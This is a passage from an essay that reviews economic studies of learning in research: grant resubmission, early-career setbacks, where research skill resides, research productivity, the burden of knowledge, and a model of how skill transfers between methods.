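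There are two simple explanations of how people get from failure to success. If each application succeeds or fails by chance, independently of earlier ones, scores should stay flat, and runs of rejections should become rarer at a steady rate as they get longer. If applicants learn from every rejection, scores should rise and long runs should be rarer still. The data fitted neither explanation. Applicants' last rejected application scored better than their first, but long runs of rejections were more common than chance would produce.

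Their model lies between the two. An application consists of many parts, such as a budget, preliminary data and a plan for managing data, and each part has a quality score between 0 and 1. For each part, the applicant looks at the best version from the last k applications. If its score is x*, she writes a new version with probability

p = (1 − x*)^α

and otherwise reuses the old one. A new version costs one unit of time and gets a random score. The number α sets how strongly she protects good parts. If α is 0.6, she rewrites a part scoring 0.2 about 87% of the time, and a part scoring 0.9 about 25% of the time.

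An applicant who remembers enough of her earlier work gradually collects good parts and has fewer to rewrite. The time she needs for the nth application, relative to the first, then falls as

T(n) ∝ n^(−γ)

This has the same form as Wright's curve, with γ in place of b. Yin and colleagues show that γ depends on how far back she looks:

- if k is below 1/α, γ is 0 and she never gets faster;
- if k is between 1/α and 1/α + 1, γ is 1 − 1/(αk);
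- if k is larger than that, γ is α/(α + 1), however large k becomes.

When α is 0.6, the first threshold is about 1.7. An applicant who looks only at her previous application (k = 1) stagnates, because once she replaces a good part with a worse one, she loses it permanently. If she looks at the last two, γ is about 0.17. If she looks at the last three, γ is 0.375, the same as if she considered all her past applications. Two equally able people can therefore have very different careers because one looks back at one more application than the other.

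Among NIH applicants who eventually won a grant, the gaps between rejections shrank by about 22% with each doubling of the number of rejections (γ of about 0.36), close to the aircraft industry's 20%. If the gap after the first rejection was twelve months, the gap after the second would be a little over nine months and the gap after the fourth about seven. The gaps did not shrink in this way among applicants who gave up, meaning those who had not applied for at least five years.

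Eventual winners and dropouts had made about the same number of attempts, and among those with many rejections, their first applications had scored about equally well. But the time between attempts already differed after the second rejection. A statistical model that used only the timing of the first three rejections could tell the groups apart moderately well. Given a random winner and a random dropout, it would rank the winner higher about 70% of the time.

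These gaps measure calendar time, whereas Wright measured hours of labour. A scientist who is losing interest in research, or has found money elsewhere, will apply more and more slowly and then stop, and her record will look like stagnation even if she has learned a great deal. Yin and colleagues consider a similar objection, that the unsuccessful group put its effort elsewhere as a hedge. They think this unlikely because the same pattern appears among company founders and terrorist groups, but hedging could still explain the pattern among scientists.

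The evidence that applications got better is also weaker than the evidence that they came faster. Among NIH applicants who later succeeded, the improvement in score from the first application to the second was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Review panels give percentile scores to little more than half of all applications, so the comparison leaves out many of the weakest.

Applicants in the model never get better at writing new parts, since the score of a new version is as random on the hundredth attempt as on the first. They improve because they keep good parts and know which ones are good. If research works this way, a laboratory's experience consists largely of working protocols, code and pilot data, which help only with projects that can use them.

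Reuse can also keep applicants stuck. An applicant who keeps a flawed part because it looks good enough is less likely to write the new version that would win. This is how the model accounts for the long runs of rejections.

Feedback is essential in Yin and colleagues' model. When applicants reused old parts but ignored their scores, their applications did not improve and they did not produce them any faster, however many they made.

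### Missing a grant by a little

The same grant system can be used to test how a single failure affects a scientist. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compares junior scientists whose R01 applications between 1990 and 2005 scored just above the funding line with those whose applications scored just below it. The two groups were indistinguishable on every measured characteristic before the decision. Only the group above the line then received the grants, which averaged $1.3 million over five years.

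The scientists who narrowly missed did better work, as measured by citations. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% for the narrow winners, and a similar gap remained in the next five years. Both groups published about the same number of papers over the ten years, counting only scientists who stayed active in the NIH system. The narrow losers also received on average $0.27 million less from the NIH in the first five years.

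Selective attrition could produce this result without any learning. A year after the decision, the narrow losers had 11.2% fewer active scientists than the narrow winners, and the gap was 11.8% in year seven.

Suppose 12 of every 100 narrow winners had also left, and that these 12 had written as many papers each as the rest but none of the highly cited ones. The share of the other 88's papers that were highly cited would then be 13.3%/0.88, or 15.1%. By this rough calculation, even such extreme screening would close only about two thirds of the gap, as long as the leavers published no more than the others.

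In a stricter test on the real data, Wang and colleagues removed the narrow winners who had the fewest highly cited papers and the most papers overall, until both groups had lost the same share of people. The narrow losers still did better.

Their other estimates are less decisive. They used a regression discontinuity design, which treats the funding line as a natural experiment and allows for gradual differences between scientists with better and worse scores. In this design, a narrow miss raised citations per paper by 34%, with a p-value of 0.046. The p-value for the effect on highly cited papers was 0.041. Either result could lose statistical significance with slightly different data. The simple comparison of papers gives much smaller p-values, but it counts each paper as separate evidence even though one scientist may have written dozens.

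If the remaining gap is real, it is not necessarily due to a gain in skill. Wang and colleagues checked whether the narrow losers had turned to more novel work, found better collaborators, changed direction or moved to another institution, and none of these explained the gap, separately or together. They suggest that effort or determination may be responsible. A group with clearly better scores and stronger earlier records did no better than the narrow losers over the following decade, which suggests that the narrow winners had not become complacent.

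Both groups kept doing research and published at about the same rate, so comparing them doesn't show what practice adds. The study does show that a setback can improve the later work of researchers who stay in the field, but it also drives roughly one in eight out.

### Slow and noisy feedback

The physicians had conditions for learning that most researchers lack. They performed about 130 similar treatments a year, saw on the screen whether the artery had opened, and could fix some mistakes immediately. Most scientists finish a few projects a year at best, and each project is different.

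Scientists complete so few projects that it is hard for them to learn from results alone. Suppose a scientist has two ways of choosing projects, and one leads to an important result 30% of the time and the other 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, she would need to complete about 290 projects of each kind. At three projects a year, that would take nearly two centuries. A physician comparing two techniques with success rates of 30% and 20% could do it in about four and a half years by treating about 130 patients a year.

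In practice, scientists learn from much more than whether a project succeeded. They see pilot results, hear objections from colleagues and read about other people's failures. This may be why the doctoral students improved more when experienced people joined the discussion. When a postdoc points out a missing control in a group meeting, the student learns in one afternoon something they might have needed six months to learn from the experiment, or might never have learned from it.

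Some of the feedback is also wrong. Wang and colleagues could treat the funding line as a natural experiment only because the scientists just above and below it were so alike, which means the decision gave those scientists almost no information about the quality of their work. A scientist who concludes from a narrow rejection that her idea was bad, or from a narrow award that it was good, has learned something false. In the model of repeated applications, a scientist with misleading scores would keep some bad parts of her application and throw away some good ones.

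Misdirected research may give good feedback on some skills and none on others. An experiment on the wrong problem still fails if the scientist contaminates her samples, and a colleague can still point out a missing control. But she won't learn from the daily work that she chose the wrong question.

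## Is research skill held by people, teams or organisations?

When a research project ends, its members take some of what they learned with them, and the rest stays with the team or the laboratory. Anyone who funds early research for the skill it builds needs to know how much leaves and how much stays. If a chemist carries the skill, she can use it on her next problem, even at another institution. If the skill depends on a team's shared routines, it may disappear when the team breaks up, and even if the team stays together, its routines may not suit the next problem. In the car plant, most of the knowledge ended up in the organisation and its equipment, but a laboratory has no assembly line that could hold it.

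### Twenty thousand biotechnology inventors

Jain (2013), in *Learning by Doing and the Locus of Innovative Capability in Biotechnology Research*, tried to separate individual, team and organisational skill by estimating an experience curve for inventors. He used the patents of 20,886 scientists in 611 American and Canadian biotechnology firms from 1970 to 2007. He measured cost as the total time that the scientists named on a patent had spent on it, which resembles Wright's labour hours. These times are estimates, because patents record filing dates but not hours worked.

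Jain measured experience for the individual scientist, for the team (how much its members had worked together) and for the whole firm. He also treated experience as specific to a technology, so a scientist with a long record in one category would count as a beginner in another. To define the categories, he merged the US patent office's more than 157,000 narrow classes into broader ones, of which biotechnology uses 1,613. Identifying the scientists was difficult because many share a name, and John Smith, for example, appears on 1,936 patents. Jain matched names by sound, location, employer and technology, among other clues, and any mistakes probably make individual experience look less useful than it is.

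Jain concludes that a firm's ability to innovate lies mainly in individuals and secondarily in their experience of working together, and that the firm's accumulated experience has no direct effect.

In one check, he allowed for forgetting by counting only recent individual experience. He tried windows from zero to 25 years, and counting only the last four years gave the best fit.

The second check deals with projects that lead to several patents. If the first patent absorbs all the laboratory time and the others need only paperwork, labour per patent will seem to fall even though nobody has learned anything. Jain therefore grouped patents that the same team had filed in the same technologies within a year of each other, and assigned each one the group's average labour. This table converts his coefficients into the fall in labour per patent with each doubling of experience:

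| Experience of | Counting only the last four years | Averaging related patents |
|---|---|---|
| The individual | 29% | 12% |
| The team | 4% | 20% |
| The firm | 10%, not statistically distinguishable from zero | about zero |

Individual and team experience help in both columns, which Jain takes as confirmation. But the team's effect is larger than the individual's in the second column, so the claim that both matter looks more secure than the claim that individuals hold most of the skill. Paperwork patents may not explain the whole difference, because the averaging also removes any real learning within a project and the two checks cover different numbers of patents (5,898 and 6,722).

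The result for firms is uncertain too. In the first check, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 6% rise in labour per patent to a 23% fall, so the benefit could be substantial. Jain also gave each firm its own constant, so he tested whether a firm gets faster as its own experience grows. His test would not detect that a firm was better than its rivals throughout the period.

He did not include a constant for each scientist in these checks. A scientist who has always been quick will have accumulated more patents than a slow one, so some of the apparent benefit of individual experience may reflect lasting differences in ability. Counting only patents from the last four years doesn't solve this, because quick scientists will also have more patents from those years.

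Work a scientist did more than four years earlier no longer made her faster. She may have forgotten what she learned, or it may have become obsolete because biotechnology changed quickly. This matters for early research whatever the cause.

Jain also reports that individual, team and firm experience reinforce one another. Scientists gain from the rest of the firm's knowledge if they know the technology themselves and have worked together before. He describes all three combinations as highly significant, but the standard errors in his table give p-values of about 0.01 or less for the two that involve the firm and about 0.1 for individual with team experience. If the pattern is real, a firm's experience is useful mainly to people who already have some of their own, and a scientist who leaves loses access to part of what made her productive.

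### Do experienced drug companies succeed more often?

An organisation might have more to learn in clinical trials, which involve hospitals, regulators and many staff, than in the laboratory work behind a patent. Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira (2005), in *Productivity in pharmaceutical–biotechnology R&D*, studied about 1,900 compounds that more than 900 firms developed in the United States between 1988 and 2000. Phase 1 trials test a drug's safety in healthy people, phase 2 trials test whether it works in a small number of patients, and phase 3 trials test it in many. For each phase, the economists counted how many compounds a firm had already taken into that phase, reducing the count by 10% a year to allow for fading knowledge. They estimated the chance that a drug would complete the phase for a particular disease.

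Experience made little difference in phase 1. The estimated chance of success was 94% for a firm that had previously tested one drug at that stage and 90% for a firm that had tested 15. The slight fall may mean that experienced firms were stricter about which drugs they took further. In phase 2, the chance rose from 69% for a firm with one earlier drug to 81% for a firm with 25. In phase 3, it rose from 51% with one to 81% with 30. Multiplying the chances for the three phases gives a beginner's drug about a 33% chance of getting through all the trials, and a very experienced firm's drug about 59%.

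Firms gained nothing extra from experience with the same type of disease. This suggests that they learn general skills, such as how to design a trial or deal with regulators, which would still be useful for another type of disease. But firms with more experience overall also had more in each type of disease (the correlation was 0.78), so the two effects are hard to separate. Firms that concentrated on fewer types of disease also did better in phase 3, which would be surprising if their skill were entirely general.

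The main result also depends on which firms the economists compare. When they gave each of the 22 largest firms its own constant, the effect of experience was no longer statistically significant. At the same level of experience, seven of the 22 had phase 3 success rates that differed from the smaller firms' by 13 to 34 percentage points. Those firms may have had better scientists or better drugs from the start, and their success may have allowed them to test so many drugs. The estimates with separate constants are imprecise, though, so they don't show that experience has no effect.

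Danzon and colleagues also found that drugs developed jointly by two or more firms were 9 percentage points more likely to complete phase 2 and 14 points more likely to complete phase 3. Drugs that small firms licensed to large ones were 13 points more likely than average to complete phase 2. If large firms are better at running trials, a small firm can use their skill without building its own. But large firms may also be good at picking promising drugs, and the economists could not tell these explanations apart.

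Drug companies may also gain from running several research programmes at once. *Scale, Scope, and Spillovers* (Henderson and Cockburn, 1996) used internal records from large drug companies to study the discovery stage, before any human trial. It measured the output of each research programme, such as one on depression, by its patent filings. Larger research efforts were more productive, partly because a company with varied programmes could use knowledge from one in another. The evidence on size is less settled than the evidence on variety, since an earlier version of the study (Henderson and Cockburn, 1993) found no increasing returns to scale.

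Neither version measures an experience curve, because a company that had just hired a large and varied staff would have the same advantages as an old company with a similar staff. But the exchange of knowledge between programmes is relevant to misdirected research. A depression programme that never leads to a drug may still help the company's anxiety programme, if it has one, whereas an isolated laboratory with the same failure would have nobody to pass the knowledge to.

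Danzon and colleagues describe a later study by the same pair, of human trials at the same companies. Companies with more varied programmes again succeeded more often, but the pattern disappeared once the analysis gave each company its own constant to account for lasting differences between them. As in the work on the 22 largest firms, it's hard to tell whether a company learned to be good or was good all along.

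### Learning before doing

Organisations may also be able to learn before they do the real work, by experimenting on a small scale. Pisano (1994), in *Knowledge, Integration, and the Locus of Learning*, tested this on 23 projects to develop drug manufacturing processes. He compared conventional drugs, which firms make by chemical synthesis, with biotechnology drugs, which they usually make with living cells. Chemical projects that put more emphasis on laboratory experiments took less time, but extra laboratory work didn't seem to speed up the biotechnology projects.

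Pisano attributes the difference to the state of theory in each field. Chemists understood their reactions well enough to predict from laboratory tests what would happen in the factory, an approach he calls "learning-before-doing". Biotechnologists at the time regarded their processes as closer to an art, so they had to learn in the factory.

With only 23 projects split into two groups, a modest benefit from laboratory work in biotechnology could easily have gone undetected. The firms also chose how much to experiment, and may have experimented most on the processes they expected to be hardest. If they did this more in biotechnology than in chemistry, it would hide a benefit.

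If Pisano is right, people in a young field with weak theory will learn less from rehearsals than people in a mature one, and will have to learn more from working under real conditions. Those conditions may not exist yet if the field is very young. Much of what people learn will be tacit, because there is no theory in which to write it down, and will stay with those who did the work. This gives early entrants an advantage that newcomers can't get from a textbook. It may not last, since a good theory would let newcomers learn in a few months what the pioneers learned over several years.

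### Losing scientists and losing buildings

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) examined what German and Austrian science departments depended on by comparing the effects of two kinds of loss. The Nazi government dismissed many scientists, and Allied bombing later destroyed university buildings. Waldinger used these events because, unlike ordinary departures and budget cuts, they did not result from how well a department's research was going.

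When a department lost 10% of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run and remained lower. Losing star scientists was especially damaging. When a department lost 10% of its buildings and equipment, its output fell by only 0.05 standard deviations and later recovered.

Output fell in the short run partly because a department with fewer people publishes less, even if the people it lost were no better than the rest. The persistence of the fall is better evidence of where the skill was held. If most of it had been in the departments' routines, replacements should have been able to learn it from the colleagues who remained, as the new shift did in the car plant. Apparently they couldn't, or the departments couldn't attract replacements of the same quality. Waldinger's comparison doesn't show how much of the loss was learned skill, because the dismissed scientists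 also took their talent and reputations with them, and a department without well-known scientists may find it harder to hire good ones.

The comparison with buildings may not apply to all of science today. A theorist in the 1930s could work in a borrowed room, but an experimental particle physicist needs an accelerator, so a modern department that lost its equipment might suffer much more than the departments Waldinger studied.

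### Laboratories that replace their members

Most members of a university laboratory stay only a few years. Conti and Liu (2015), in *The (Changing) Knowledge Production Function*, reconstructed the membership of every laboratory in the biology department of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from its annual reports, and matched the members to their papers. The average laboratory had ten members, of whom five were postdocs, three graduate students and two technicians. Most postdocs stayed two to four years and most students five to seven. Permanent staff scientists were rare.

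From these figures, about two of the eight trainees would leave in a typical year. Within five years, most of the people who knew how to run the laboratory's experiments would have gone. The laboratory head stays, but may not have done an experiment for years. The laboratory could keep the knowledge only if those who left had first taught it to newcomers. Feldon and his colleagues found that students' skills grew faster when postdocs joined in laboratory discussions, which is consistent with experienced trainees passing on their skills.

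New members also took longer to become productive. Between 1970 and 1995, the average training period rose from five to six years for graduate students and from three to four for postdocs. Later trainees published their first paper later and wrote fewer papers as first author. Conti and Liu suggest that each generation may have more to learn before it can contribute, which economists call the burden of knowledge. But they point to a shortage of permanent jobs too, which would keep people in training longer regardless of what they needed to learn, and to laboratory heads who kept trainees on because of pressure to publish.

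Differences between laboratory heads seem to account for part of the increase in training time. Students who started in 1990–1995 trained for about 14% longer than those who started in the 1970s. When Conti and Liu compared only students who had worked for the same head, the difference shrank to about 6% and was no longer statistically significant. For postdocs, the difference fell from 23% to 15%.

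About 35% of the trainees published nothing while they were in the laboratory, although they may have learned techniques that they used elsewhere, or taught some to the people who did publish. The department is one of the strongest in the world, so these numbers may not be typical. Less famous laboratories can't count on a steady supply of postdocs, so a single gap in hiring could leave them with nobody who knows how to do a particular experiment.

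## Do whole fields become more productive as work accumulates?

When a postdoc leaves, her laboratory may lose her skill with a difficult experiment, but the field keeps the papers she published. A field's stock of findings therefore grows every year, which may make each year of research more productive than the last. Research may also become less productive as findings accumulate, because each easy discovery can be made only once.

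Growth economists put both possibilities into one equation, the idea production function:

dA/dt = a·S·A^φ

Here A is the stock of ideas, dA/dt is the rate at which new ones arrive, S is the number of researchers, and a is a constant. The exponent φ (phi) determines how the existing stock affects new work. If φ is above zero, each researcher finds more as the stock grows, because later work builds on earlier work. If φ is below zero, each researcher finds less, because the easy findings are running out, which economists call fishing out. If φ is zero, the two effects cancel.

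Economists usually care about percentage growth, which they get by dividing new ideas by the existing stock. Growth per researcher is then a·A^(φ−1), which falls as A rises whenever φ is below 1. When the stock of ideas doubles, the two measures change as follows:

| φ | New ideas per researcher | Percentage growth per researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | doubles | unchanged |
| 0.5 | up 41% | down 29% |
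| 0 | unchanged | halves |
| −1 | halves | down 75% |

With φ at 0.5, researchers benefit from all earlier work, yet an economist who measures percentage growth will find them becoming less productive. Growth can still continue if the number of researchers, S, keeps rising. If S grows at a steady rate n, the stock of ideas eventually grows at n/(1 − φ), so with φ at 0.5 and 2% more researchers each year, ideas grow by 4% a year indefinitely.

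### Eighteen times as many researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures research productivity by dividing the growth rate of some output by the effective number of researchers behind it. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That growth rate hardly changed for decades, but sustaining it takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher is less than one eighteenth as productive by this measure. The paper also found rising research effort and falling research productivity across a range of other industries, products and firms. A review of this and related evidence, What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, also concludes that innovation generally, but not always, gets harder.

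The chip figures are consistent with accumulated knowledge still helping researchers. If density doubled every two years for 45 years, it doubled about 22 times, while the eighteenfold rise in researchers is about four doublings. Steady growth requires the number of researchers, S, to rise in proportion to A^(1−φ), where A is chip density and a positive φ means that past advances make researchers more productive. So 1 − φ is roughly 4.2/22.5, and φ is about 0.8. By this rough calculation, each researcher today adds about 300,000 times as many transistors to a chip every year as a researcher did in the early 1970s.

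The number of transistors added is hardly a fair measure of skill either, since going from one billion to two billion isn't a million times the achievement of going from one thousand to two thousand. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* makes a related objection, accepting that progress is getting harder on the measure Bloom and colleagues chose but questioning why that measure should be the benchmark. Percentage change is a reasonable measure of economic growth because living standards compound. But it doesn't show whether researchers have learned anything, because each doubling is a new task for chip designers, not a repeat of the last one.

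Research effort also produces improvements that a single measure leaves out. Engineers who made chips denser were also trying to make them cooler, faster and more reliable. If they spent a growing share of their time on those other aims, some of the apparent decline in productivity would come from counting all the effort but only part of the result.

### Costs that fall on schedule

The evidence from technology costs seems more encouraging. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested rival rules for predicting costs against 10 to 39 years of cost and production records for each of 62 technologies, including aluminium, beer and transistors. Wright's law ties cost to cumulative production. A generalised Moore's law has cost falling by a constant percentage every year, regardless of what anyone does. Goddard's law ties cost to annual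 production, so that only economies of scale matter. For each past year, the researchers fitted the rules to the data available by then, forecast later costs, and measured the forecast errors.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law did worse over short periods, which suggests that experience matters in addition to scale, but the gap was small, so scale probably matters too. Production rarely fell much in these industries, so the researchers couldn't separate scale from experience as cleanly as the cutbacks at Boeing's wartime plant allowed. A rule that combined Wright's law with a time trend fitted past data well but predicted badly, which suggests that learning is hard to distinguish from outside progress.

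Wright's law and Moore's law performed so similarly because an experience curve can appear without any learning when production grows exponentially, as Nordhaus's model illustrates. The economist Devendra Sahal had already shown that if cost falls at a rate m each year and cumulative production grows at a rate g, cost follows Wright's law with an exponent of m/g. Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production did grow roughly exponentially in almost every case, and that the exponents they measured were close to m/g. Their records show that costs tend to fall steadily as production accumulates, but they don't establish how much the producers learned.

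Even the improvement that does occur is only roughly steady. Using records ending in 2009, the researchers forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11.

### How costs can fall while research gets harder

Falling costs and falling research productivity may look like a contradiction, but both can happen in the same factory. Suppose a factory on an 80% curve has made 1,000 units, and the latest cost $100. Suppose also that its engineers put in one researcher-year for every 100 units it makes. Over the next four doublings of cumulative output, the figures are:

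| Cumulative output | Unit cost | Researcher-years since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100 | – |
| 2,000 | $80 | 10 |
| 4,000 | $64 | 20 |
| 8,000 | $51.20 | 40 |
| 16,000 | $40.96 | 80 |

Four doublings, each cutting unit cost by a fifth, bring it down to 0.41 of its starting value, but the last doubling takes eight times as much research as the first. If cumulative output doubles every three years, unit cost falls by a fifth every three years while the research staff grows from about 3 people to about 27. A plot of unit cost will show steady progress, but research productivity, which Bloom and colleagues measure as the rate of progress divided by the number of researchers, will have dropped to an eighth of its starting level.

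This may not matter to the company. The first step saved $20 a unit and the fourth only about $10, but by then the factory was making eight times as many units a year. The fourth step therefore saved about four times as much a year as the first, for eight times the research. Each researcher-year saved about half as much as at the start, a much milder decline than the drop to an eighth.

The two measures agree in general as well. Let A be the inverse of unit cost, so that a product at half the cost counts as twice as good, and let E be all the research effort so far. If cost follows an experience curve in E with exponent b, then A grows as E^b. Each extra unit of effort adds an amount proportional to E^(b−1), which in terms of A is A^(1−1/b). Since S researchers add S to E each year,

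dA/dt = a·S·A^(1−1/b)

If research effort generates the experience, an experience curve is equivalent to the idea production function with φ equal to 1 − 1/b, where b is the curve's exponent. On an 80% curve, where cost falls 20% each time cumulative effort doubles, b is about 0.32 and φ is about −2.1. φ would reach zero only if b were 1, meaning that cost halved with each doubling. An experience curve of ordinary steepness therefore implies that each new improvement takes more effort than the last.

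A field's costs can fall without its researchers becoming more productive, and effort per improvement can rise while they are still learning. Suppose researchers became 3% faster each year at any given kind of problem, while the typical remaining problem needed 5% more work each year. Effort per result would rise by nearly 2% a year, which would hide their learning.

### The burden of knowledge

Besides fishing out, results may take more effort because newcomers have more to learn as a field's knowledge grows. Benjamin Jones (2008) makes this argument in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (Bloom's co-author is a different Jones). He starts from Newton's remark that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants, and adds that "one must first climb up their backs". Published findings accumulate, but each new researcher has to learn them from scratch.

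As a field accumulates knowledge, newcomers can train for longer or learn a narrower part of it. In Jones's model, the knowledge a person acquires is the breadth of their expertise multiplied by the depth of the field. If the depth doubles and people train long enough to learn 20% more, each person's breadth shrinks to 60% of what it was. A project that once required the knowledge of two people would then require that of three or four.

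Jones looked for these responses in the records of 2.1 million American patents granted between 1975 and 1999:

- The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and the rise appeared in all 36 of the technology categories he examined.
- Inventors' average age at their first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade.
- Inventors working alone became less likely to switch technologies between one patent and the next, by about 6% per decade. Jones treats this as a sign of narrower expertise.

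Jones left teams out of the last comparison because a team can patent in a new area by adding a specialist. The result on age is less secure than the others. Patents don't record birthdays, so he looked up 224,152 inventors on a public website and found a unique match for 56,281. The matched inventors weren't a random sample, though adjusting for the differences he could observe had little effect on the trend. He also counted only people whose first recorded patent came after 1985 and between the ages of 25 and 35, to avoid mistaking an experienced inventor's first patent in the data for a first invention.

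Jones also found that the time between an inventor's successive patents had not changed over the years. If so, inventors were named on patents as often as before, but each patent named about 35% more of them. The total number of patents divided by the number of inventors would then have fallen by about a quarter, assuming that the averages apply to the same people. An inventor who felt as productive as her predecessors would have been contributing a smaller share of each patent.

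Jones also compared technologies by the amount of knowledge behind their patents, which he estimated by counting the patents each one cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Patents with more knowledge behind them had larger teams, and their solo inventors were less likely to change fields. Teams averaged 2.91 people for drugs and 1.41 for amusement devices. But inventors' age at their first patent hardly differed, and was about 29 in 31 of the 36 categories. A simple version of the theory would predict that inventors start later in drugs than in amusement devices.

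Jones's explanation is that people choose their field as well as their training. If drug research required far more study for the same income, fewer people would go into it, and those who did would face less competition and earn more. People shift between fields until all are about equally attractive, and they are then willing to train for about as long in each. Deeper fields, where there is more to learn, instead have narrower specialists and larger teams. Training gets longer over time because a growing population makes each invention more valuable and study more worthwhile. The explanation fits all the patterns, but Jones built the model to explain them, so the fit is weaker support than a successful prediction would be.

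Starting to invent later matters more if careers don't also end later. Jones (2010), in *Age and Great Invention*, reports that the average age at which people produce notable inventions and ideas has risen steadily over the past century, and that innovators are productive for a shrinking part of their lives. He adds that the loss is especially serious if raw ability is greatest in youth. Conti and Liu's finding that training grew longer in MIT's biology laboratories fits this account, although the shortage of permanent jobs may explain some of the increase.

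Jones notes that the burden of knowledge affects growth in much the same way as fishing out, so we can't distinguish them using figures for a whole field. The two call for different remedies, though. If the remaining discoveries are hard by nature, little can be done except to hire more researchers, but if newcomers take too long to learn what is already known, a good textbook or a simpler theory would help everyone who comes later.

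Jones's model also includes crowding. Innovators in the same specialty partly duplicate each other's efforts, so ten times as many innovators produce less than ten times as many ideas. If, for illustration, the useful effort in a field grew as the number of researchers to the power 0.7, 18 times as many people would do only about 7.6 times as much useful work, and more than half of the extra effort would be lost to duplication. Early researchers in a small field avoid most of this loss, whatever their skill.

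### When Soviet mathematics reached the West

Patent trends can't show that the growth of knowledge makes teams larger, because over the same decades travel and communication became cheaper, and funders may have come to prefer larger groups. A good test would use a sudden jump in the knowledge available to some researchers but not others.

The collapse of the Soviet Union came close to being a natural experiment in how accumulated knowledge affects a field. Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work that their Western colleagues had barely seen, and it became available after 1990. Because the Soviets were much stronger in some parts of mathematics than in others, *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2013) compares subfields that suddenly gained a lot of new knowledge with subfields that gained little. Suppose, with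 invented figures, that average teams grew from 1.3 to 1.7 authors in the Soviet-rich subfields and from 1.3 to 1.5 in the others. The shared trend would then account for 0.2 of the growth in the Soviet-rich subfields, and the new knowledge for the other 0.2. Cheap phone calls and e-mail would affect both groups, so they should not explain the difference between them.

Teams grew more in the subfields where the Soviets had been strong. Scholars there also increased their citations of earlier Soviet work more than scholars elsewhere did, and became more specialised, as the theory predicts if they had to absorb new material.

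Teams are unlikely to have grown only because Soviet mathematicians emigrated and Western ones began to write papers with them. The published version of *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2016) reports that teams also grew outside the United States, and that the effect was unrelated to how many Soviet scholars had settled locally. Subfields could still have differed in other ways that mattered after 1990. For instance, e-mail could have made joint work easiest in the areas where the Soviets excelled.

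The study concerns how mathematicians organised their work, and larger teams don't necessarily produce more mathematics per person. In the idea production function, the arrival of Soviet results is a jump in A with no extra work by Western researchers. If φ is positive, this should have made each of them more productive. But some might have learned that a theorem they were close to proving had been proved in Moscow years before, and the emigrants competed with them for posts and journal pages. The growth of teams is evidence that accumulated knowledge changes which skills people need, but it is weak evidence about the sign of φ.

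### Are young fields different?

The equation with a constant φ cannot represent an early phase in which a field gets better at research before the easy results run out, though such a phase is plausible. Suppose ten laboratories enter a new field, and each spends two months of every six-month project building its own way of measuring the outcome. If one of them publishes a method that all ten adopt, projects take four months and the field produces 50% more with the same people. A shared definition of the problem could also help, because laboratories measuring the same thing can build on one another's results. Eventually few such savings would remain, and the growing burden of knowledge would begin to outweigh them.

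There is little direct evidence for this phase. Jones's comparison of technologies fits part of it, because inventors in areas with less accumulated knowledge work in smaller teams and switch fields more easily, so they can presumably start contributing to a new area sooner. But an area with little accumulated knowledge isn't necessarily young. People have made amusement devices, for example, for a very long time. The comparison also concerns what newcomers must learn, and doesn't show that people already in the field are becoming more productive.

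The cost records aren't much help either. Nagy and colleagues used whatever data were available for technologies with at least ten consecutive years of records, so a technology that its makers abandoned after three years would not have qualified. Fields probably go through a similar selection. Those whose members agreed on good methods grew and attracted historians and economists, while those whose members never agreed may have left only a few scattered papers. A list of successful fields would therefore make early shared methods look more reliable than they are.

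Early progress can also look like learning when it isn't. In the factory example, the first 10 researcher-years cut the unit cost by a fifth, and later the same cut took 80. The first engineers made faster progress because little had been done, not because they were eight times as skilled. Anyone of equal ability would have found the same savings. Similarly, a field may make many discoveries in its first decade because little has been explored, and its researchers might have little extra skill to take to other fields.

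Separating the two would require records of the hours researchers spent on comparable tasks from a field's first years, before anybody had a reason to keep them. A comparison like the one in mathematics might work better. If a shared dataset or instrument reached some laboratories in a young field a few years before others, the difference between the early and late laboratories would show how much it helped.

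If shared methods do matter early, some of the value of misdirected research would go to people who had no part in it. A team might spend three years on the wrong question and still develop a measuring technique that every later team uses, a benefit that wouldn't appear in any record of the team's own skill. A good shared definition of the problem lets everyone's work add up, but sharing a definition is riskier than sharing methods. If the definition is bad, a whole field may become steadily more efficient at answering a question that doesn't matter, and newcomers will learn the mistake as part of their training.

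## How much skill survives a change of research direction?

A researcher who discovers that she has spent five years on the wrong question keeps some of her skill, but some of it may be useless for the next question. Whether the five years were still a good investment in her depends on how much of her skill transfers.

### Skill as knowledge of a hidden target

*Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1996) presents a well-known economic model in which a person chooses among a series of methods, each better than the last when used skillfully. Skill in a method means knowing its best setting, which people can discover only by using it, as a biologist has to find the right temperature and timing for a new laboratory procedure.

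Number the methods n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and call the best setting for method n θ_n. On each project the person picks a setting z, then sees what the ideal setting would have been on that occasion, y = θ_n + w, where w is random noise. Her output is

q = γ^n·[1 − (y − z)²]

where γ is greater than 1, so a better method multiplies whatever she achieves. She does best by setting z to her best guess of θ_n. If x is the variance of her belief about θ_n, and s is the variance of the noise, her expected output is

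γ^n·(1 − x − s)

Skill in this model is simply a low x. Each project lowers x to x·s/(x + s). Some of her knowledge still applies when she moves to the next method, because the two targets are related:

θ_(n+1) = √α·θ_n + ε

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much carries over, and ε is the new part of the target, about which she knows nothing. If ε has variance v, her uncertainty after the move is α·x + v.

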